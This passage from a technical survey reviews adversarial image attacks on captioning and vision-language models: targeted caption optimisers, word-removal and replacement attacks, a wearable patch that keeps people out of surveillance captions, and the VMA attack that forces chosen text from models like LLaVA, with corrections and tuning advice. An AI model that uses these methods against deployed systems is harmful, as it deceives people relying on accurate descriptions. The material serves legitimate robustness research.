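3. It adjusts the pixels by gradient steps to raise the average log probability of the caption over these fillings, minus the distortion penalty.
4. It goes back to step 1 with the altered picture, for up to 50 rounds.

Apart from the error from dropping unlikely words, the average in step 3 plus a term that stays constant during the step is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true sum. Raising the average therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity the attacker cares about.

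In the example with "man" at 0.7 and "dog" at 0.3, step 1 returns those two numbers. Step 3 then raises the probability of "holding" after both words, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. But these weights don't account for the fixed word that follows. "A man holding" contributes 0.35 of the total probability of 0.38, so if "holding" is the third word, the second is "man" with a probability of 92%. An exact calculation would use that figure and give much less weight to "a dog holding".

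### Beating the strongest competing caption

The second optimiser is a latent structural support vector machine. Yu and Joachims (2009), in *Learning Structural SVMs with Latent Variables*, developed the general method for predicting outputs with several linked parts when some of the relevant information is unobserved. They tried it on problems such as finding which noun phrases in a text refer to the same thing. Xu and colleagues apply it to the pixels of one picture instead of the weights of a model:

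1. Fill the open positions from left to right with the most probable words. In the first example this gives "a man holding".
2. Find the strongest competing caption. At each fixed position, every wrong word gets a bonus of 1 on its log probability, and the best-scoring word wins.
3. Adjust the pixels to raise the log probability of the filled-in target and lower that of the competitor, again with a penalty on distortion.
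4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, then return to step 1, for up to ten rounds.

If the model gives "riding" a probability of 0.4 after "a man" and "holding" 0.5, the bonus raises the score of "riding" to ln 0.4 + 1 = 0.08, while "holding" scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. "A man riding" is therefore the competitor, although the model already gives "holding" a higher probability. It remains the competitor until "holding" is about 2.7 times as probable as "riding". After that, step 2 normally finds the target itself, so the two log probabilities cancel and only the distortion penalty affects the pixels.

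Show-and-Fool's margin loss for whole captions uses a similar hinge, but it only compares each target word with the alternatives at the same position, assuming all the earlier words are correct. The competitor in step 2 continues from its own earlier words, so the loss here also covers captions that go wrong early and then continue fluently.

The second optimiser is faster because it follows one filling instead of several. On whole captions, it took an average of 28 seconds per picture on Show-Attend-and-Tell, compared with 95 for expectation maximisation, and 15 seconds on Show-and-Tell, compared with 36.

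### Results for a single word

Xu and colleagues attacked three captioning models, using 1,000 MSCOCO pictures for each. The third model, SCST, has an attention mechanism like Show-Attend-and-Tell but is trained with reinforcement learning to raise a caption-quality score. For every picture, they used five target captions that the attacked model had generated for other pictures, for a total of 5,000 attempts per model. In the one-word test, they fixed the first word of the target caption and one random word from positions 2 to 7, and left the other words unconstrained. They stopped at position 7 because their graphics cards ran out of memory.

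An attempt succeeds if the chosen word appears at its assigned position. The L2 distortions below are averages over all attempts, including failures, with λ = 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1. The last row, from Xu and colleagues' supplementary experiments, is for Show-and-Tell with a different encoder.

| Model and encoder | Success, expectation maximisation | Mean L2 | Success, support vector machine | Mean L2 |
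|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | 89.1% | 3.03 | 85.0% | 5.25 |
| SCST, ResNet-101 | 63.4% | 4.37 | 56.9% | 5.99 |
| Show-and-Tell, Inception-v3 | 46.1% | 2.26 | 28.7% | 4.55 |
| Show-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | 38.2% | 2.73 | 30.8% | 4.07 |

Expectation maximisation did better on both measures in every row. The 56.9% success rate for SCST may be a misprint, because Xu and colleagues list a recall of 65.0% for the same test, and the two must be equal when only one word is scored.

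The gap between the 46.1% on Show-and-Tell and Show-and-Fool's 97.1% for one keyword does not measure how much harder the attack becomes when the word's position is fixed. Xu and colleagues attacked a different trained copy of the model and did not tune the trade-off for each picture.

Fixing more words often made the attack more successful. With every word fixed, expectation maximisation succeeded on 99.3% of attempts on Show-Attend-and-Tell. This fell to 91.5% with one word left open, 75.9% with two and 56.0% with three. Xu and colleagues explain that uncertainty about an open word carries over to the fixed words after it. The support vector machine still succeeded on 75.3% of attempts with three open words, so expectation maximisation gained no advantage there from keeping three candidates per position. This may be because it optimises for several possible fillings, although the model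 will write only one.

The 63.4% success rate for SCST reflects a weakness of the optimiser. Xu and colleagues took the single words from the same target captions they used for the whole-caption attack, which succeeded on 99.2% of attempts on this model. A perturbation that produces the whole caption also puts the chosen word in its place, so SCST is almost always vulnerable to the one-word attack, at a mean distortion of 5.20 instead of 4.37. A tester who needs one word at one position can also write a plausible caption around it and target the whole caption.

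The same approach may help on Show-and-Tell, though at about twice the distortion. Expectation maximisation produced the whole caption in only 44.0% of attempts, but it put 66.4% of the target words in the right positions, an average that includes the easy first word.

### Where the picture enters the decoder

Show-and-Tell was the hardest of the three models to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its decoder receiving the image features only at the start, so the gradient of a fixed word must pass back through every earlier step to reach the pixels. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST supply the features at every step, which gives the gradient a direct path.

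If each step passed on 70% of the gradient, for example, the gradient from a word at position 7 would be only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% as large as the gradient from a word at position 2, because it passes through five more steps. The actual reduction per step varies, and Show-and-Tell's decoder is a long short-term memory network, which is designed to limit this fading.

*Show and Tell* supplies the image features only once because supplying them at every step produced worse captions. The paper attributes this to the network picking up noise in the image and overfitting more easily. The choice to supply them once was about accuracy, but an attacker also needs the network to be sensitive to noise in the image.

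The difference in encoders can't explain the gap by itself. When Xu and colleagues gave Show-and-Tell the same type of encoder as the other two models, ResNet-101, its one-word success fell from 46.1% to 38.2%. The whole-caption results also fit their explanation, since both models that receive the picture at every step were above 99%. However, those two models have attention, which weights different parts of the picture at each step, and Show-and-Tell doesn't. Separating the two causes would require comparing models that differ only in how often the decoder receives the features.

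Attention affects where the perturbation falls. On Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, the changes were concentrated in particular areas of the picture, while on Show-and-Tell they covered all of it. In two examples that Xu and colleagues examined, most of the points the decoder attended to were inside the altered areas. They expected this, because a pixel gets a larger gradient at a step when the model attends more to its area.

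As further evidence, Xu and colleagues broke down the Show-and-Tell results by position and found that success fell at later positions with both optimisers, for single words and for whole captions. A longer gradient path would cause this, but there are other possible causes. A single word at position 7 has five open words before it, any of which can change the rest of the sentence, and in a whole caption one early mistake can displace everything that follows. The same breakdown for Show-Attend-and-Tell would help, because a similar fall there would count against the gradient path as the cause. Until someone does this, a tester should report success separately for each position, since an average depends on the mix of positions tested.

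### Frequent word pairs

Captioning models learn which words usually go together, so a fixed word that breaks a common pairing is hard to force. In one of the failed support vector machine attacks on Show-Attend-and-Tell that Xu and colleagues report, the target was "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer". A reader would fill the gaps with "group" and "a", but the model generated "A small of people playing soccer in a field".

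The second gap went wrong because "playing soccer" is a frequent pair in the training captions. The optimiser fills gaps from left to right, so it chose "soccer" without accounting for the fixed words that follow. The caption would then have to continue "playing soccer game of soccer", which hardly ever occurs, so the last three fixed words are lost. The same weakness probably explains "small", which is common after "a" but makes no sense before "of people".

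In another failure, the target was "a ___ is ___ in", but the model generated "A man is holding a brothers in his hand". Almost any word can follow "is", so fixing it did little to steer the next word. That word, "holding", then influenced the word after it strongly enough to keep "in" out of position 5. No later fixed word constrained the sentence either. "In" appeared two places later, so this caption would pass a keyword test for "in" but fail the fixed-position test.

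A caption can also pass the fixed-position test and still be useless to an attacker, because the test ignores grammar. One attack on a picture of a bathroom fixed "riding" as the third word and produced "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom". Most readers would notice that something was wrong with that caption. Another attack changed a caption about a red and white airplane in the sky to "A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite", which is odd but grammatical. A tester should therefore read a sample of the successful captions or have another model score their fluency.

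The choice of target sentence matters for the same reason. Xu and colleagues tried two captions in the passive voice, including "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog". Show-Attend-and-Tell produced both, but the other two models produced neither. None of the three produced a clause like "which is orange" after a noun. Two pictures are too few to give a success rate, but the trial suggests that a failed target word is worth retrying in a more ordinary sentence.

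### The disputed whole-caption rate

Chen and colleagues reported that Show-and-Fool produced the whole target caption for 95.8% of images. When Xu and colleagues ran the attack for comparison, it succeeded on 52.3% or 65.9% of attempts, depending on the loss function. Both teams attacked a Show-and-Tell model that used an Inception-v3 encoder, and both counted only exact matches as successes.

The 52.3% comes from a loss that simply maximizes the target words' logits. Chen and colleagues used that expression only as a step in deriving their margin loss, so the figure does not replicate any result they reported. Xu and colleagues also point out that the expression wrongly treats the denominator of the softmax as a constant. The denominator depends on the picture, so an attack can raise a target word's logit and its competitors' logits by the same amount.

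The 65.9% is for the margin loss, the same type that gave 95.8%, but with different settings:

| | Chen and colleagues | Comparison by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | c searched for each picture, starting at 1 | λ fixed at 1, equivalent to c = 1 |
| Margin | 1 | 10,000 |
| Attempts | 1,000 pictures, one target each | 1,000 pictures, five targets each |
| Success, margin loss | 95.8% | 65.9% |

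The trade-off is the most likely main cause. If three pictures needed a c of at least 0.5, 5 and 50, an attack with c fixed at 1 would succeed only on the first, while Chen and colleagues' search over c would succeed on all three. In Xu and colleagues' own tests of whole captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the success rate of expectation maximisation varied widely with the trade-off setting λ, from 99.3% at λ = 0.1 to 94.0% at λ = 1 and 41.3% at λ = 10.

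The margin of 10,000, which Xu and colleagues took from the default in the published code, may also have lowered the success rate. No word ever leads by that much, so words already in place stay in the loss and continue to affect the changes to the pixels. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in their own support vector machine on Show-Attend-and-Tell at λ = 1, where raising the margin from 1 to 10 lowered success from 92.5% to 80.3%.

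The strongest evidence that the set-up explains the gap is the 71.3% result for expectation maximisation in the same comparison. When no words are open, there is nothing to estimate, and the objective becomes the log probability of the whole caption minus λ times the squared distortion. This is equivalent to the log-probability version of Show-and-Fool, with c = 1/λ. Chen and colleagues got 95.4% with that version, so the difference must come from the search over c, the targets, the trained model or the details of the optimisation. The equivalence also means that the comparison does not show expectation maximisation to be a better method for whole captions, and Xu and colleagues themselves say that there is no clear winner.

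The checkpoint, or trained copy of the model, also needs checking. For the comparison, Xu and colleagues built their methods on the Show-and-Fool code and ran all the attacks on one checkpoint, but they used their own checkpoints for their main experiments. Expectation maximisation succeeded on 71.3% of whole captions in the comparison and 44.0% in the main experiments, even though the lower λ in the main experiments should have made success easier. The software also differed, so the checkpoint may not explain the whole difference.

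The source of the target captions could matter as much. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues took them from the attacked model's own captions, as Chen and colleagues had done, and they reused the "selected" 5,000 captions for the comparison. They don't make clear whether the Show-and-Tell checkpoint attacked in the comparison had written those captions. If another checkpoint had, some may have been sentences the attacked one would hardly ever produce.

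Chaturvedi and Garain later ran Show-and-Fool and reached 95.1%, which supports the higher figure for an attacker who can tune the attack to each picture. The 65.9% is a fair estimate only for an attacker who runs it once with those fixed settings. A tester who gets a similarly low rate should search over c, set the margin to 1 and take new targets from the checkpoint under test before concluding that the model is robust.

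## Removing or replacing one word while keeping the rest

Show-and-Fool's keyword attack puts a word into the caption and lets everything else change. Changing "a dog lying on a sofa" to "a cat lying on a sofa" is harder, because the attack also fails if the sofa disappears from the caption. Removing "knife" from an otherwise correct caption is harder for the same reason. In both cases, the loss has to change one word while preserving the others.

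### An objective with two terms

A general form of this loss, for perturbations under a fixed size limit, is

loss = change term + β × hold term

The change term falls as the model gets closer to making the change the attacker wants, and the hold term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the rest of the original caption. The weight β sets how important it is to the attacker to keep the rest, and it is 0 in a keyword attack.

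For a replacement, both terms can be negative log probabilities. The change term is −ln p(new word), and the hold term is the sum of −ln p over all the other words, with the edited caption as the decoder's input. By the chain rule, the total at β = 1 is −ln p(edited caption), the objective of a whole-caption attack. An attacker with white-box access can therefore replace a word by targeting the whole edited caption. However, the success rates above 95% for whole captions come from sentences the model had written for other pictures. An edited caption may be less natural, such as "a boat lying on a sofa", and the rate could then be much lower.

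An invented example shows the effect of β. Three perturbations of the same size give "cat" and the remaining words these probabilities:

| Perturbation | p("cat") | p(rest, after "a cat") | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.41 | 11.62 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.20 | 3.98 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 2.32 |

The optimiser selects A at β = 0.1, B at β = 1 and C at β = 5. With A, the model writes "cat" but probably changes the rest of the sentence. With C, "dog" may still have a probability of 0.6, and greedy decoding would then keep "dog" and the attack would fail. Under sampling, the chance of getting exactly the edited caption is the product of the two probabilities, which is 9% for A, 30% for B and 24% for C.

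A hinge loss like the one in Show-and-Fool reduces the conflict. Once the score for "cat" leads by the margin, the change term has no gradient, and the rest of the search goes toward keeping the other words. Allowing a larger perturbation also helps, since it can often satisfy both terms. Testers should still try several values of β, because the same attack can look powerful or precise depending on the value chosen.

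Removal is different because the attack may have no edited sentence to use as a target. The keyword loss takes the minimum over positions because the keyword only has to appear once. A removal loss needs the maximum because some other word has to outscore the unwanted word at every position. Otherwise the attack might remove "knife" from the fifth position while the model still writes it in the ninth.

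The hold term also can't compare captions position by position. If "a man with a knife in a kitchen" becomes "a man in a kitchen", the words "in a kitchen" are all still there, but they appear three positions earlier, so the comparison would count them as changed.

### Removing a word from the caption

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, made removal with the rest intact a task of its own. They call it masked image captioning. Their method, Show, Mask, and Tell, trains a generator that produces the noise and leaves the captioning model as it is. The loss has three terms:

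- Word removal regularisation penalises captions that still contain the target word.
- Captioning accuracy regularisation penalises damage to the description of everything else.
- Noise filtering regularisation acts on the noise itself.

Ji and colleagues designed an attack whose objective includes a term for changing the target word and a term for keeping the rest of the caption. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words and maintained 97.3% and 97.4% accuracy. They also built a benchmark from MSCOCO and proposed a measure called Attack Quality for judging such attacks.

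The result depends on what "accuracy" means, and the paper's abstract says only that it concerns "the remaining visual content", without giving a formula. It could be the share of pictures for which the rest of the caption stayed intact, or the share of a caption-quality score that the attacked captions retained. The second is more likely, because the paper cites all the usual scores that compare a caption with human-written ones, including BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr.

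The two readings support different claims. If 97.3% is a share of pictures and each picture has one target word, then at most 2.7% of attempts damaged the rest of the caption. At least 93.8 − 2.7 = 91.1% of attempts on the first model would then have removed the word without damaging the rest. On the second model, the minimum would be 89.3%.

If 97.3% is an average score, it does not imply any such minimum. Every caption might have lost a little, or one in twenty might have lost about half its score. Like BLEU, a quality score can also change very little when one word is wrong, such as "phone" instead of "knife" in "a man holding a knife".

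Failed attempts can also inflate an accuracy figure, because an attack that leaves the caption unchanged scores 100% for keeping the rest of it. The effect is small here: if the 6.2% of attempts that failed on the first model left the caption unchanged, the average over the successes would be 97.1% instead of 97.3%. The difference could be large for an attack that succeeds half the time, so a tester should measure the rest of the caption on successful attempts only.

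*CaptionFool* dates the word-removal attack by Ji and colleagues to 2022, but this is probably a mistake rather than a reference to a successor to the 2020 paper. The CAPatch paper by Zhang and colleagues cites the 2020 paper for the same kind of attack. DBLP, an index of computer science publications, lists three 2022 entries under the name of the first author, Jiayi Ji. None of them is an attack, and the one on captioning is about how to train the models.

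### Hiding a person from a camera

Zhang and colleagues removed words from captions using a physical object, CAPatch, which is a printed square worn on clothes. In their scenario, a surveillance system turns video into a written log, and a burglar wants "a man is opening the door" to become a harmless sentence. A keyword hiding attack aims to keep any mention of a person out of the caption. They chose 11 words to hide, including "person", "man", "woman", "people" and "player".

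The two patches that fooled only the image classifier, making it output "bus" or "bird", removed words such as "person" and "man" from just 11% or so of captions.

CAPatch hides the keyword by making the model output a complete, unrelated sentence, such as "A bird is flying over a body of water". The main term of its loss is a hinge on the logits of that sentence, with a margin of 1, as in Show-and-Fool. Often the model outputs a different sentence that doesn't mention a person either, which also counts as hiding.

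Two further terms increase the patch's influence on the model. The first is for Up-Down, a captioning model whose encoder is an object detector. Up-Down passes on features only from the boxes in which it detects something, so a patch outside those boxes has no effect. This term raises the detector's scores for boxes that overlap the patch. In one example, it increased the number of boxes containing the patch from two to four.

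The second term raises the decoder's attention to the patch only while the model writes content words such as "bird" and "flying", because the decoder relies more on the preceding text to produce words such as "a" and "of". Without this term, the model captioned one picture "A man is flying a kite in the water", which still contains the man. A suitable weight on the term produced the target caption, but too much weight made the model focus on one object and write "A bird is flying over a bird".

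Printing and filming also blur the patch's fine detail, so the attacker penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep its colours smooth. To make the patch work at different distances and angles and in different light, the attacker pastes it at random places in many pictures during training, each time with a random size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and minimises the average loss. This is called expectation over transformation. In a simulation, a patch trained at 150 pixels wide still hid the keywords more than 81% of the time after the researchers shrank it to 120 pixels wide, which removes 36% of its pixels.

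For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained patches with two earlier methods on the same pictures and also tried random noise. All patches were 150 by 150 pixels in a 600 by 600 picture, and the target was the bird caption. For each model, the hiding rates come from about 2,000 test pictures whose original captions contained one of the 11 words.

| Patch | Hidden, Show-Attend-and-Tell | Hidden, SCST | Hidden, Up-Down | Chosen caption, range over the models |
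|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.8% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Show-and-Fool | 23.1% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Support vector machine of Xu and colleagues | 44.5% | 48.1% | 28.2% | 9.7–29.9% |
| CAPatch | 93.2% | 93.3% | 79.3% | 72.5–90.2% |

The noise row is the baseline for the removal rates, and it is low enough that nearly all of CAPatch's success comes from the optimisation. The two earlier methods were designed to make a separate perturbation for each picture, so their low rates here are weak evidence of how well they remove words when used that way.

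Across six target captions and three models, CAPatch hid the keywords in 86.0% of cases on average and produced the chosen caption in 80.1%. For "A bathroom with a sink and a mirror" on Show-Attend-and-Tell, however, it hid the keywords less often (77.4%) than it produced the caption (81.5%), although hiding should be easier because none of the six captions mentions a person. This is probably because the hiding test used only pictures with people, which are harder to make the model describe as a bathroom.

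In the physical test, four volunteers wore a printed patch of 30 by 30 cm that filled about 5% of the picture. The researchers filmed each of them with an iPhone 12 for five seconds at each of five resolutions and ran every frame through SCST. Keyword hiding succeeded in 92.4% of frames and the chosen caption appeared in 73.1%. These averages cover very different conditions:

| Video resolution | Keywords hidden | Keywords hidden, weakest volunteer | Chosen caption |
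|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 76.8% | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| 480p | 86.5% | 47.3% | 68.9% |
| 720p | 98.8% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| 1080p | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| 4K | 100% | 100% | 95.4% |

At the lower resolutions, the hiding rate was lowest for a man in a dark blue jacket. For the other three volunteers, it never fell below 98%. At 1080p, the rate stayed above 80% from 0.9 to 3.2 metres, and in a hallway with almost no light (2 lux) it was still 100%.

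The 3,000 frames come from 20 five-second videos of four people. The 150 frames in each video are nearly the same picture, so the full set is weaker evidence than 3,000 separate photos would be. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often SCST leaves out the same volunteers when there is no patch, so it is unclear how many of the omissions the patch caused.

The list of hidden words lacks "child", "lady" and "guy", so a caption about a child in a hallway would pass.

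CAPatch has no hold term to keep the rest of the caption unchanged, and its tests don't measure whether other words change. All six of its target captions are unrelated to the scene, and one about a bird over water would look odd in the log for a front door. Zhang and colleagues do mention one caption a burglar might want that would keep the door, "The wind is blowing the door". But a patch with one fixed target sentence can't preserve the rest of the caption, because the rest differs from picture to picture. An attacker could instead train the patch with a separate hold term for each training picture, built from that picture's own caption without the person. The results for CAPatch don't show whether that would work.

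### Replacing an object and what depends on it

The recolouring and texture attacks by Bhattad and colleagues can target one or two words of a caption. In one example, recolouring the picture changed "stop sign" to "cat sitting", and adding texture changed it to "umbrella is". Neither pair is a like-for-like replacement in meaning. "Cat sitting", for instance, puts an action where the caption had named only an object. Keeping the other words in place therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the description still makes sense.

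Vision-language models make the problem harder for the attacker, because a user can ask further questions. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, give the example of a picture with an apple that the attacker wants the model to take for a baseball. An attack might get the answer "a baseball" to a question about what the picture shows, then fail when the user asks what is below the baseball. Their method has three steps:

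1. A segmentation model finds the pixels of the object from a text description, such as "stop sign".
2. An inpainting model erases those pixels and paints in the new object, such as a 50 mph speed limit sign. The result is an edited picture in which the surroundings are the same.
3. The attacker adds a small perturbation to the original picture until its features match those of the edited one.

The third step is feature matching, as in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, but the target is a copy of the source picture with one object changed. Because this edited copy serves only as a target, a person looking at the attacked picture should still see the stop sign.

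When the target is an edited picture, the attack doesn't need a separate loss term to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. The vision encoder divides the picture into patches and outputs a list of features for each. Suppose there are 600 patches and the only edit is to a sign that covers 40 of them. The loss compares the features of every patch with those of the same patch in the edited picture, so 40 comparisons push the picture's features towards the new sign and 560 keep the surroundings as they were. The separation isn't perfect, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

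The baseline attack instead perturbs the picture until its embedding, from a model like CLIP, is close to the text embedding of "a baseball". The picture's embedding is a single vector that doesn't represent the background separately, so the objective doesn't specify which parts of the picture to keep.

The examples show the resulting errors. When the attacker tried to turn the number 31 in a picture into a safety helmet, the baseline made the model report a person's head under the helmet. When the goal was to turn a phone into boxing gloves, the model under the baseline attack still described the man as focused on his phone. With the edited picture as the target, it described him as focused on the gloves.

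Jang and colleagues also changed the optimiser. Their version, Contrastive-Adv, minimises the distance to the edited picture's features minus 0.3 times the distance to the original picture's features. It applies random rotations, flips and resizing during the search.

Subtracting the distance to the original picture works much like lowering β. If the distances are squared, they add up patch by patch. In a background patch, the edited and original pictures have nearly the same features, so the two distances are nearly equal and the loss keeps only about 70% (1 − 0.3) of the penalty for changing that patch. In the patches that contain the object, the subtraction pushes the perturbation further from the original.

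### Testing the answers that should stay the same

Jang and colleagues built a test dataset of 100 pictures with 1,001 questions. When the object changes, the answers to 499 of the questions should change and the answers to the other 502 should stay the same. They mainly targeted LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model.

For a question whose answer should change, the score is 1 if the attacked model's answer is at least as similar to the reference answer for the edited picture as to the one for the original. Five vision-language models supplied these reference answers, and a majority decided the score. The table gives results when no pixel value may change by more than 16/255. Lower average ranks are better. The similarity column covers six ways of comparing sentences by meaning.

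| Attack | Changed answers, BLEU | Changed answers, similarity models | Average rank, answers that should change | Average rank, answers that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the text, standard optimiser | 0.607 | 0.431–0.519 | 1.544 | 1.354 |
| Match the edited picture, standard optimiser | 0.625 | 0.489–0.547 | 1.495 | 1.241 |
| Match the edited picture, Contrastive-Adv | 0.768 | 0.625–0.651 | 1.282 | 1.287 |

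With the same optimiser, switching the target from text to the edited picture raised the BLEU-based score by only 0.018. Contrastive-Adv added another 0.143, so most of the improvement on answers that were meant to change came from the optimiser. The edited picture helped more clearly with answers that were meant to stay the same. Contrastive-Adv lost part of that gain, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the subtracted term. This is a small trade-off between success and collateral change in a real attack.

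The scores need to be compared with a baseline from unattacked pictures, because a tie counts as a success and a wrong answer can still be closer to the new reference than to the old one. The weakest optimiser scored 0.313 with BLEU at a limit of 4/255, where it probably changed few answers. Unattacked pictures might therefore score around 0.3, and a score of 0.768 would then include some successes that the attack did not cause.

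A limit of 16/255 is also high, at eight times the 2/255 that Lu and colleagues allow in retrieval. Contrastive-Adv's advantage nearly disappeared at 4/255, where it scored 0.457 and the text-matching baseline scored 0.435. At the same limit, matching the edited picture with the standard optimiser scored 0.383, below the baseline. Matching hundreds of patches probably takes more noise than matching one vector. On LLaVA 1.6, a newer version of the model, Contrastive-Adv scored 0.561 at 16/255 and the baseline scored 0.439.

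Jang and colleagues ranked the three attacks on collateral change because the similarity scores for all three were nearly identical on the questions whose answers should stay the same. Without ties, the three attacks' ranks would average 2, but all the ranks in the table are well below that, so ties must have been common. The ranks show which attack disturbed the other answers least, but not how many of the 502 answers stayed the same.

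Scores per question also don't show how often all the answers about a picture are suitable. If each of five questions about the new object had a 0.768 chance of a suitable answer, independently of the others, all five answers would be suitable only 27% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because answers about the same picture tend to succeed or fail together. A tester can measure it directly by counting an attack as successful only if every answer about the object changes and every other answer stays the same.

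## Controlling single tokens in current vision-language models

Unlike early captioning models, current vision-language models generate text from a prompt as well as an image, so the probability of each token is p(next token | prompt, image, tokens so far). An attacker who tries to change a single word by computing a perturbation with the prompt "Please describe the image" has optimised it for that prompt only.

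The decoder is a large language model, which often writes much more than a one-line caption. In an example from *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the open model Qwen2-VL used 311 tokens to describe a cat on an armchair. In a text that long, "the third word" is rarely a useful target, and an attacker who wants to keep the rest of the description has far more text to preserve. However, the decoder now combines the picture's features with the text at every step, which helps the attacker because the gradient from any output token has a direct path back to the pixels, as in Show-Attend-and-Tell.

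### Words of more than one token

Suppose a model describes a picture with "The picture shows an army tank", and the attacker wants "ambulance" after "an". The model has no single token for "ambulance" and writes it as "amb" followed by "ulance" (an invented split). Three perturbations give these probabilities:

| Perturbation | "amb" after "an" | Strongest rival | "ulance" after "amb" | Strongest rival | Greedy decoding writes | Chance of "ambulance" under sampling |
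|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | "army", 0.30 | 0.40 | "er", 0.55 | "an amber" | 24% |
| B | 0.35 | "army", 0.50 | 0.98 | "er", 0.01 | "an army" | 34% |
| C | 0.60 | "army", 0.30 | 0.90 | "er", 0.05 | "an ambulance" | 54% |

Greedy decoding produces the word only if each of its tokens is the most probable at its step, so only C succeeds. Under sampling, the probability of the word is the product of the two token probabilities, and even C fails in 46% of runs. An attacker who can submit the picture three times would still have a 1 − 0.46³ = 90% chance of getting "ambulance" at least once. A tester should therefore run each attacked picture several times and report the share of runs that contain the word.

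The keyword loss from Show-and-Fool can handle words split into several tokens if it scores each starting position by the largest gap among the word's tokens. If "amb" leads by 2.0 and "ulance" trails by 1.0, the gaps are −2.0 and 1.0. The larger gap correctly shows that the word is incomplete, whereas the sum, −1.0, would wrongly indicate success. The attacker also has to compute the score of "ulance" after "amb" rather than after "army", the token in the model's current output.

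If the original text had been "a tank", the attacker would also have had to change "a" to "an". Success should be measured on the finished text, because a model may have different tokens for the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

### The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack

VMA, an attack by Wang and colleagues (*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, NeurIPS 2025), makes a vision-language model output a chosen text. The attacker has white-box access and adds a perturbation δ to the image I, changing no pixel value by more than ε, to maximise P(target | prompt, I + δ), the probability of the whole target text. This objective is the same as in a whole-caption attack, except that it includes a prompt and caps the perturbation instead of penalising distortion.

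Wang and colleagues first tried projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. At each step, PGD moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, then pulls any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. PGD failed to produce the target text on LLaVA with random pairs of prompts and pictures. They attribute the failure to approximation errors at each step, local optima, and the break in the gradient where PGD pulls a value back to the limit.

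VMA avoids the pull-back with a change of variables. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the lowest allowed value is max(x − ε, 0) and the highest is min(x + ε, 1). The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number z, and the attacked value is

lowest + σ(z) × (highest − lowest), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid σ always lies between 0 and 1, so every z gives an allowed pixel value. With x = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the allowed range is 0.469 to 0.531. The pixel stays at 0.5 when z = 0, rises to 0.524 when z = 2, and rises to just under 0.531 when z = 10. The tanh substitution in Show-and-Fool only keeps pixels within the valid range, while this one also limits each pixel's change to ε.

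The Adam optimiser updates z using two running averages for each pixel value, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It sets the step by dividing the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel moves by nearly the full step each time. If the sign keeps flipping, the average gradient is close to zero and the pixel hardly moves, whereas PGD would push it back and forth by full steps.

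The published algorithm needs two corrections. It subtracts a step based on the gradient of P, which would make the target less probable. It also uses the raw product of probabilities, which can be so small that a 32-bit floating-point number rounds it to zero. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.001 each give 10⁻⁶⁰. Minimising the sum of −ln p over the target tokens solves both problems.

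In a test on the open model Phi3, the attack succeeded in 71% of cases without the change of variables or momentum (Adam's running averages), and needed 104 steps on average. The change of variables alone raised success to 79%, momentum alone to 88%, and the two together to 96%, with an average of 26 steps. Simpler optimisation thus often worked on Phi3, although it failed on LLaVA, but it makes a model look more robust than it is. The learning rate, which scales the steps, had an even larger effect, with success rising from 10% at a rate of 0.001 to 46% at 0.01 and 90% at 0.1.

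### What the manipulation test measured

For the main test, Wang and colleagues combined 5 prompts (3 safe and 2 unsafe), 10 pictures and 10 target texts. Each percentage below therefore covers 100 attempts.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 97% | 100% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2-VL | 91% | 90% | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Phi3 | 96% | 93% | 78% | 92% | 88% |
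| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 93% | 78% | 92% | 90% |

Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL have identical rates for the first four prompts. This is unlikely for two different models, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. Wang and colleagues use caps of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 but do not say which one applies to these rates.

GPT-4o judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Its published instructions were to decide whether the target output had manipulated the response. They included the picture, the prompt and the response, but had no separate field for the target text. A response with one wrong word could pass, and perhaps one that ignored the picture could too. Wang and colleagues call string matching suitable for this task, and it would give a more reliable success rate.

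The targets in this test are whole texts. For one target, the attack made all four models describe a picture of boiling pasta as "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." Wang and colleagues claim precise control of each token because an exact match requires every token to be correct. But they did not measure how often VMA can change one word and keep the rest of the model's original answer. They also report that the attack gets harder as the target gets longer, so trying to change one word in a long description by targeting the whole text could often fail.

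The closest of these experiments to a one-token test used a yes-or-no question about whether an object was present in each of 518 pictures that contained it. Without an attack, the models wrongly answered no in 0.34% to 6.69% of cases. Under an attack capped at 4/255, they answered no in 98.97% to 100% of cases.

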